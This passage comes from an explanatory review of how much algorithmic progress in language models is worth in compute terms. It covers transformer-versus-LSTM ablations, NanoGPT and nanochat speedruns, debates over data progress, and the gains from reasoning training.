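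Because of this difference, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute. If a developer trains a transformer with ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much as before, to match it. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the team estimated an advantage of about 77-fold, well above the 7.2-fold that Ho and colleagues found when they added a separate term for transformers to their formula.

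The other scale-dependent improvement was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and training tokens to the more even balance of Hoffmann and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit rather than measuring it. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss was correct, put in the model sizes and token counts that the older advice implies, and worked out how much less compute a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss. By this calculation, the two policies are nearly equivalent below about 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and by a factor of more than 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

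This calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice and then switched, which is unclear for many models. It is also debatable whether fixing a badly balanced run counts as a better method. Davidson and colleagues' definition of the compute-equivalent gain would exclude this saving because it requires the old method to use its compute well.

The team then combined these results for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

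| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the total. "Everything else" is the combined gain of 1.33 from the reverted components and a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than the total. The team lists several possible reasons for the gap, including better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents and many small improvements that they did not test.

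Earlier versions of the study gave somewhat different numbers. In the November 2025 version, the total was 6,930, with a similar share from scale-dependent changes. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives the same total. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that ran the experiments, summarized a version that extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its figure for notable models of 2025. At that scale, the same two changes account for 91 percent.

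Most of the 3,360-fold gain was available only to developers who could afford large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates only about a 20-fold gain from all the progress since 2012. Physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude (OOMs) over the same period. Compute's share of the growth in effective compute is therefore 66 percent using the 3,360-fold gain (3.5 OOMs) and 84 percent using the 20-fold gain (1.3 OOMs). The difference is an interaction between compute and methods, and the experiments do not show which of the two should get credit for it.

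*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) makes the same comparison using the older figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months if compute grew as it actually did, but about every 13 months if compute stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to transformers.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

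Because the exponents differ, the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. In the mixture-of-experts example from Gundlach and colleagues, the recipe stays the same and only compute grows. The models' gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises roughly as the 0.39th power of the transformer's compute. The advantage therefore grows by around 70 percent a year with rounded exponents (4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7), close to the published figure.

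Both baselines are valid. The LSTM baseline measures how much more compute a developer still using LSTMs would need, and this amount keeps growing. But no leading developer would train an LSTM today, so the growth does not further reduce the compute that current models need.

Estimates that start from the methods of 2012 or 2014 can therefore show steady algorithmic progress for years after an important discovery, because larger training runs keep increasing its measured value. A forecaster who expects new discoveries to continue at that rate would unknowingly be extrapolating growth in compute.

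The zero rate is less certain than the 63 percent, because the team did not train any mixture-of-experts models and took the constant factor of 2 from earlier studies. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both found that the gain increases with compute. If it does, even a comparison with ordinary transformers would show yearly progress, although growing compute would still be the cause. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000. Changes that help equally at every scale would then account for only about 3 percent of the total's logarithm.

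### Experiments with larger models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had earlier divided improvements into two types. Compute-independent improvements help by a similar factor in small and large runs. Compute-dependent improvements help little, or even hurt, until the run is large enough.

They first estimated gains from published results. The transformer's gain was 20 to 50, compared with 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. They classed all three as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they classed as compute-independent, gave about 1.7 each. These figures are rough. For example, the upper estimate for the transformer compares it with an ensemble of convolutional networks on a translation task, a baseline that uses a lot of compute.

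In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI about the same study, Josephson (2025) attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to compute-dependent improvements. On a logarithmic scale, their share would instead be 86 to 89 percent if the published estimates could simply be multiplied. This is close to the 88 percent from Gundlach and colleagues, but it is weak confirmation because the transformer accounts for most of both totals.

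Sanderson and colleagues then tested five changes on two reduced versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added each change to a plain baseline and trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full model needs. The gain is the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the modified model needs, so a gain below 1 means that the change increased the compute required.

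| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in an order that suits the memory of a graphics processor. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but compute-equivalent gain measures operations, not time. Its true gain should therefore be exactly 1, so the result of 1.06 gives some idea of the measurement error. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism, and it mainly makes the finished model answer faster.

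Neither of the two compute-dependent changes reached a gain above 1, so the experiments never showed the benefit that defines a compute-dependent improvement. The team still considers the results a confirmation of their classification, because these changes did badly in the smaller model and came close to a gain of 1 in the larger one. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. The 3.5-fold gain that Josephson highlights is the result for the smaller model.

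The published results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, the case for compute dependence is somewhat stronger than those gains suggest.

The combined gain here was close to the product of the separate gains, unlike in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. In the smaller model, the three separate gains multiply to 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. A likely reason for the difference is that Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to a simple model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one. When components depend on each other, adding one without the rest helps a model less than removing it from a complete model harms it. This explanation is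 tentative because the two experiments also tested different components and used different training settings.

#### Whether small experiments can find large improvements

Josephson concludes that developers needed large amounts of compute to discover and validate the most valuable methods. Tom Davidson, who helped propose the compute-equivalent gain, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though only a few organizations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of modern processors is small for a leading company but very large for an independent researcher or by the standards of a few years ago.

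Some improvements are easier to detect in small experiments than others. In the newer experiments, a transformer with a few million parameters already beats an LSTM several times over, so a small laboratory could have noticed the advantage even if it could not have measured its full size. The gain from balancing model size and the number of training tokens is nearly absent below 10²⁰ FLOP, so researchers would probably have missed it in small runs. They might also have discarded sparse attention after testing it in a model with 50 million parameters.

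### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 65,000 times larger. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with that budget, which is about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. Nobody knows whether an LSTM would keep improving along the same curve, or could even train successfully at that size.

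Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. When they kept the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the 2023 total ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with their central estimate of 3,360. Compute's share would range from 72 percent down to 61 percent. When they changed the exponents without keeping the curves close to the measurements, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because its curves still match the experiments at one point. In every case, the switch to transformers and the better balance of size and tokens accounted for most of the gain.

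The 25 percent change amounts to about 0.0065, much more than the statistical error in the exponents, which is at most 0.001. How well the team tuned the models is a larger concern. They searched for the best learning rate at 11 sizes for each type, using 5 percent of the full training tokens in each trial. But they took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study that predates training on large web collections. Researchers have spent years improving the settings for transformers and much less time on large LSTMs.

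The LSTM setup inherited dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, from the 2017 study's recommendations. Removing it from a small LSTM lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take roughly eight times as much compute. The team fixed this problem, but other settings they did not test could also be holding the LSTM back. If better settings helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the exponents would be closer together and the extrapolated gain would shrink.

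Other studies give the result some support. The transformer exponent of 0.093 lies within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokenizer and similar text. An earlier study of speech recognition also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. However, several earlier studies found that exponents changed little between architectures. Hoffmann and colleagues found a transformer exponent of 0.154, and the team attributes the difference to different data and a different tokenizer. The team's reconstruction nevertheless uses its own exponents for the switch from LSTMs and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the balance between model size and training tokens.

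The experiments may also understate some gains because each training passage was only 128 tokens long. Much of the transformer's practical value comes from using long texts, and the team expects the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on text length too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the study as conclusive evidence that a constant multiplier is the wrong model of algorithmic progress. The measurements support this for the comparison of transformers and LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 within or just below the range where the team trained models. The size of the advantage at modern budgets is a projection. The evidence for the other major scale-dependent change, the better balance of model size and training tokens, comes from a formula, not the team's own training runs.

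#### What the experiments left out

The team ran no experiments on data. Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets, because datasets differ in how predictable they are and a model does best on text like its training text. The team cites a study that found a 10-fold efficiency gain for one modern dataset, though most older web collections in that study were within a factor of 3 of one another. If better data contributed a factor of 3 and better tokenizers 1.68, the total gain would rise from 3,360 to about 17,000, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. But the team considers both factors highly uncertain, and multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect.

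Data gains might also change with scale. Forethought cites a research claim that filtering training data helps small runs but harms sufficiently large ones. If so, a gain measured on small models would overstate the benefit at the frontier, whereas small-scale tests understate the benefit of transformers.

Post-training is also missing, and so is everything that improves test scores without lowering the pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models may succeed too rarely. But Forethought knows of no experiment that measures reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain at several sizes. Such an experiment would be hard to design because the result also depends on the data and all earlier training stages.

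## Old and new recipes retrained side by side

Ablations replace parts of a modern model with older ones, which often fit badly into the new design. Other researchers keep each recipe whole. They pick a result that an old recipe achieved, reach it again with a newer recipe, and compare how much compute the two runs used.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown used public code to train image classifiers newer than AlexNet until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The most efficient, Google's EfficientNet-B0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, would have given an improvement of about 11 times. The 44-fold reduction applies only to reaching AlexNet's accuracy.

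In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits in postal codes. After reproducing the original result, he replaced the loss function, the optimizer and other training methods with current ones but kept the network at its original size. The error rate fell from about 4.1 percent to 1.6 percent, and adding more training images lowered it further. He changed the methods and the data one at a time, so he could separate their effects, which nobody can do by comparing two released models.

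### Speedruns

Language model researchers now have an ongoing contest of this kind, the NanoGPT speedrun, which machine learning researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text in the shortest time. They all use eight NVIDIA H100 processors. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

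The first record was 45 minutes. By March 2026 it had fallen to 1.43 minutes, and a June 2026 post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page reports a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Taken at face value, the 31-fold gain in the 22 months to March 2026 is about 6.5-fold a year, far above most estimates from released models.

Most of that speedup came from catching up with published research. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, used an AI coding tool to help classify the contest's 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas account for about 14 percent of the speedup. The starting recipe resembled GPT-2's, so the first records mostly applied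 five years of published research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new invention, the Muon optimizer, which DeepSeek and other developers later adopted for models thousands of times larger.

The gain therefore covers the whole period since GPT-2. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation experiments, spreads it over the seven years from 2019 and gets a factor of 1.6 a year. His experiments had implied almost the same rate, 1.58, for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023. The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun rate implies 6.8 times. Gundlach suspects that contestants overfit their recipes to the benchmark and that his experiments missed some improvements.

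#### Seconds and operations

A contestant can save time without doing less arithmetic, for example by keeping the processors busier. With the help of AI tools, Gundlach estimated the training FLOP behind each record and found that such savings contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest. The rest of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. The engineering gains were small partly because the 2024 starting code was already fast.

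Another breakdown attributes a larger share of the gains to engineering. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings for 16 changes made while the record fell from about three minutes to 2:20. Ten changes to the model or its training saved 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved 9 seconds, about a third of the listed savings. The two accounts cover different periods, and both are imprecise because the first relies on AI estimates of FLOP and the second on guesses at the effect of each change.

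The choice of what to count matters more when the comparison goes back to 2019. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since the original GPT-2. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster attention code. Gundlach estimates a reduction in cost of about 75-fold. Both nevertheless find that FLOP efficiency improved 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

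#### Diminishing returns

Further gains have become expensive. METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some settings may change. Over two weeks and about 10,000 training runs, two AI agents cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or by 2 percent. This result is weak evidence about progress in general, because this track forbids new architectures and data.

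Speedrun gains may also shrink in larger models. Contestants can tune the recipe for one size, and Jordan has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Gundlach found slightly larger gains in the small models than in the medium ones. Unlike the switch from LSTMs to transformers, none of the speedrun's techniques clearly becomes more valuable with more compute. So the contest leaves out the kind of improvement that produced most of the gain in the ablation experiments.

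### What a 600-fold fall in cost contains

Contestants in Karpathy's nanochat project have a different target, which is to beat the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. They may change the training data as well as the recipe. According to Mintlify's copy of the rules, a change must also work for models of different depths, which discourages tricks that suit only one size.

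In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy calculates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 run took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, or about $43,000 at the prices of the time. In January 2026 his nanochat beat GPT-2's score after about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen almost 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data but does not divide the gain among them.

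In later records, a single change of data shortened the run more than two earlier rounds of changes to the recipe combined. According to the *nanochat* repository, the recipe changes, made in early February, cut the run from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, replacing the training text with NVIDIA's ClimbMix collection cut it to 2.02 hours. RepoPilot lists a later record of 1.65 hours, from an automated search for improvements. At $24 an hour, that run costs about $40, roughly 1,100 times less than in 2019.

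These contests measure different mixtures of inputs:

| Measure | Held constant | Free to change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun time | Hardware, data, target loss | Recipe, engineering | 35-fold since May 2024 |
| Optimizer-track steps | Data, architecture, target loss | Optimizer and some settings | 2 percent over two weeks |
| Nanochat time | Hardware, target score | Recipe, engineering, data | 1.8-fold, January to March 2026 |
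| Nanochat cost against GPT-2 | Target score | All of these, plus hardware and its price | 1,100-fold since 2019 |

#### Byrnes's argument against steady exponential progress

A 600-fold fall in seven years is a halving about every nine months, close to the eight months Ho and colleagues estimated for algorithms alone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the resemblance is misleading. He suggests the 600 might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The learning algorithms would then have improved by only about 26 percent a year and account for a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

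Byrnes's factors are guesses, chosen so that they multiply to 600, and he says that he has never trained a language model. Published figures allow a rough check. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy has estimated, the formula 6ND gives about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The repository lists about 4 × 10¹⁹ for nanochat, which is some 20 times less. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data imply 40 times less. Gundlach says that the uncertainty about GPT-2's training could move his own estimates threefold either way, so the 20-fold and 40-fold figures are compatible.

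Byrnes's hardware factor of 6 also holds up, although Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell about 11-fold. Gundlach's estimate uses 1,979 trillion operations per second as the speed of an H100, which is NVIDIA's figure for arithmetic that can skip zeros. Ordinary training runs at no more than about half that speed, and halving it gives a factor of about 5.5. A factor of 6 for hardware and 20 for arithmetic leaves 5 for engineering, twice Byrnes's guess. This would mean that OpenAI's original run used only about a tenth of its chips' peak speed.

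Byrnes uses these categories to argue that, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training tokens, better learning algorithms have cut compute needs by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for later ideas such as Muon. Engineering gains can be large when the starting code is poor, but they are limited because a processor cannot be more than 100 percent busy and a number cannot take less than one bit.

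Byrnes also thinks that companies count some engineering gains twice. Suppose a developer's chips do useful arithmetic 60 percent of the time. The developer buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40 percent until engineers restore it to 60. The engineers could fairly claim a 1.5-fold gain, but multiplying the larger number of chips by 1.5 would overstate the growth in effective compute. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of Amodei's figure of 4x a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. After a reader objected that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not an average over seven years, Byrnes reworded the passage, but he still doubts that progress was much slower in 2020.

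#### The reply from published data

The longest reply to Byrnes claims that open data "pretty strongly contradicts" him. Its most concrete evidence is about engineering. Large training runs achieved 30 percent of peak speed in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 percent in 2024. That is less than a twofold improvement, whereas the first version of Byrnes's post had allowed up to 20-fold from engineering. The figures count against the size of his estimate but support his broader point that engineering cannot sustain an exponential trend, and he used them when he revised the post.

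The reply also lists more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and says that the field has produced more than 40. One of the researchers answered that the paper covers only the period up to 2023 and deliberately excludes Muon, long-context methods and reinforcement learning. The list shows that Byrnes's factor of 10 may be too low, but not by how much, because it gives a compute saving for hardly any of the techniques and ablations have found that separate savings overlap.

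The last piece of evidence is a comparison on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 using about a tenth of their compute. The reply treats this as a tenfold saving without distillation or synthetic data. But Gopher is the older model, so the comparison measures a difference between developers, not progress over time. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes for the other two. Better data could explain the whole gap.

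Judging by nanochat, Byrnes is probably right that learning algorithms alone did not improve threefold a year for small models. His factors for algorithms and data together come to 1.7 a year, the same rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. The evidence does not settle the matter for large models, because nanochat uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the larger Olmo 3 model. Comparing only 2019 and 2026 also cannot show whether progress was steadily exponential or came in a few sudden jumps.

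### Whether algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's account. Beren Millidge gives it an even larger role in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* and wants forecasters to model it as a separate term. Epoch AI follows Millidge's argument.

Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Millidge believes that no affordable amount of compute would let a model trained on Llama 2's data catch up. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question answering designed to raise its benchmark scores, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He guesses that Llama 2 contains more knowledge about obscure internet forums, but no benchmark measures that.

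The argument depends heavily on experience, and Millidge admits it is "theoretically just vibes." The comparison of the two models also mixes several changes, since Qwen3 had both better data and more of it. He allows exceptions, including reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and thinks new architectures and optimizers had begun to matter more by the time he wrote. To settle the question, he proposes training models with recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, using the same compute throughout. He expects most of the gain to come from the data.

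#### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran such an experiment, comparing seven years instead of two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which its makers filtered from a far larger web crawl with software that predicts which text will improve a model.

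They trained the models from scratch at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and text length of 2,048 tokens. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on text held back from training. They scored the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Then they worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's score.

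At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for 66 percent of the two gains together and model recipes for 34 percent, which fits Millidge's bet.

Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. They found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year (interval 1.49 to 1.65), or about 15 times over six years (range 11 to 20). That is about a third of the 44 obtained by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

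Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because a simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But independent gains in scores don't necessarily translate into independent savings in compute. Suppose better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If every tenfold cut in compute lowered scores by 5.5 points, the better data would allow a 12-fold cut in compute at the same score, the better recipe a 3.5-fold cut, and both together a 43-fold cut. But if the combination loses 7.7 points for every tenfold cut, because scores fall faster in very small runs, the 9 points allow only a 15-fold cut. The remaining 12 percent of variation could also include a real overlap between new recipes and new data, along with noise from the tests.

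This changes the shares. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 starting point, the credit depends on which input comes first:

| Order | Gain from data | Gain from models | Data's share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Models first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Shapley value | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Data contributes more than models in either order, although the two are nearly equal with models first. The 66 percent figure applies to neither order, because it is a share of a 44-fold gain that no model in the experiment achieved.

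The size of the data gain is still in dispute. Gundlach doubts that most progress is data progress, and estimates that better text at a fixed quantity saved only a factor of 2 to 4 over roughly the same period. Karpathy had matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with less than a tenth of the original's tokens, using educational web pages. Gundlach attributes much of this saving to how OpenAI used its data. GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times, and its developers did not know the best balance of model size and tokens. Patel and Han reduced the balance problem by choosing the best model size for every combination, and still found a 12-fold gain. But educational text resembles the questions in these benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training on material close to the test.

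Results for individual years are noisy. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in plain English. One later recipe did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty in the model gains to be larger than their error bars.

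#### What a small experiment leaves out

The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into the larger Olmo 3 model. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less in large models. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can absorb nearly everything, and heavy filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Newer collections could also have an advantage in large runs because they are bigger. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply, but a much larger run would exhaust it.

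Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues model research, whose main achievement, in their view, was to make large training runs possible. As models, text lengths and clusters of processors grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much architecture work has removed these obstacles. A recipe that would have failed at 10²⁵ FLOP can still train normally at 10¹⁹, so a comparison at the smaller size gives its replacement little credit. This is plausible, and it would mean that some of the progress usually credited to compute depended on better models. But the experiment doesn't show how much, because it never reaches the sizes at which the old recipes fail.

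The study also leaves out tokenizers, long texts and techniques that only make the finished model cheaper to run. These omissions, along with any gains that grow with scale, may explain why the joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is far below the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found. The study omits synthetic text and material written by paid experts, the data that Millidge thinks matter most. It therefore supports his claim for filtered web text but does not test it for these other kinds of data. On mathematics or programming benchmarks, it might well have found that data accounted for a larger share of progress.

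The omission also affects how well the historical gain predicts future progress. Most of the collections are selected from the same web crawl, and developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far. Patel and Han expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data cannot extend that stock without making models worse. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data can't do this, but they did not test it.

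## What reasoning training and longer thinking each added

The experiments that retrain models with old recipes mostly stop after pretraining, so they leave out the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into a reasoning model. This training improves the model and also leads it to write much longer chains of thought before it answers. Unlike the training, which the developer pays for once, the longer chains of thought add to the cost of every use.

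### The first reasoning model in units of pretraining compute

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1. They collected the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve, S, that gives a benchmark score for each amount of pretraining compute. They then found the point where the curve reaches o1's score and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's:

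gain = S⁻¹(o1's score) / GPT-4o's training compute

On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9 for o1-high, the setting in which o1 thinks longest. For OpenAI's early reasoning models as a group, the gain was also on the order of ten on MATH Level 5 and on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems modeled on a US high-school mathematics contest. Ho and Berg had no Mock AIME score for o1-high.

Ho and Berg think that o1 most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o. Accounting for a full 20 percent would lower the gain on GPQA Diamond from a factor of 9 to about 7.5. The fitted curve is a bigger source of error. It attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods, as in Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, so the estimate for o1 may be too low.

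The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning models did barely better than ordinary ones on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. They suspect that reasoning training helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, because this gives a clear training signal.

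The factor of 9 describes the step from GPT-4o to the first reasoning model. Developers have since changed both their base models and their reinforcement learning.

### Switching thinking off

To separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking, Ho and Berg needed a model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had described the model without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the assumption plausible but does not confirm it. Other model families lacked a clean pair of models with and without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained partly on output from an early version of the reasoning model R1.

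The improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off measures what training changed, and the further improvement with thinking on measures what longer thinking added. The central estimate of the total gain was a factor of about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The two parts were roughly equal on a logarithmic scale, so a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

However, Claude 3.7 with thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. If the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to the logarithm of the token count, the longer answers with thinking off would explain between a quarter and a half of the gain that the even split credits to training. Training's share would then fall from 50 percent to between 26 and 38 percent.

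Experiments with open models suggest that this problem is common. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes training three Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning while thinking was switched off. As accuracy rose, the models' answers became longer and contained more reflection, and their internal activity became more like their activity in thinking mode. A score with thinking off therefore includes some of the benefit of longer thinking.

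The comparison can even give the wrong direction. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already reason received further reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 10.0 to 26.7 percent with thinking off, but fell from 45.8 to 22.2 percent with thinking on. The team concluded that most of the apparent gain came from how its test extracted answers, not from better reasoning. The contest has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to five more correct answers. A larger model in the same project did improve with thinking on.

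### Comparing answers of equal length

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that most of the gain came from longer answers. He had earlier reanalyzed the Claude data by plotting Claude 3.7's scores at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it used. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the scores lay close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 was slightly below that line, and the gap shows what training added at equal answer length. Ord credited the rest of the rise to longer answers.

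| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares differ from Ho and Berg's even split partly because Ord corrected for the length of answers with thinking off and measured in percentage points instead of compute. A straight line cannot continue to 100 percent, so the share for longer answers on OTIS Mock AIME is probably too high, but Ord found that an S-shaped curve still gave them the larger share.

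Ord's calculation adds training first and longer answers second, and the order affects how much credit each gets because the two interact. Nobody has published the score of Claude 3.5 with answers 30 times as long. If it would have gained nothing from the extra length, adding length first would credit all 34 points on MATH Level 5 to training. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, would then be 20 points for training and 14 for longer answers, or 59 percent and 41 percent. Ord says that the training made the longer answers useful.

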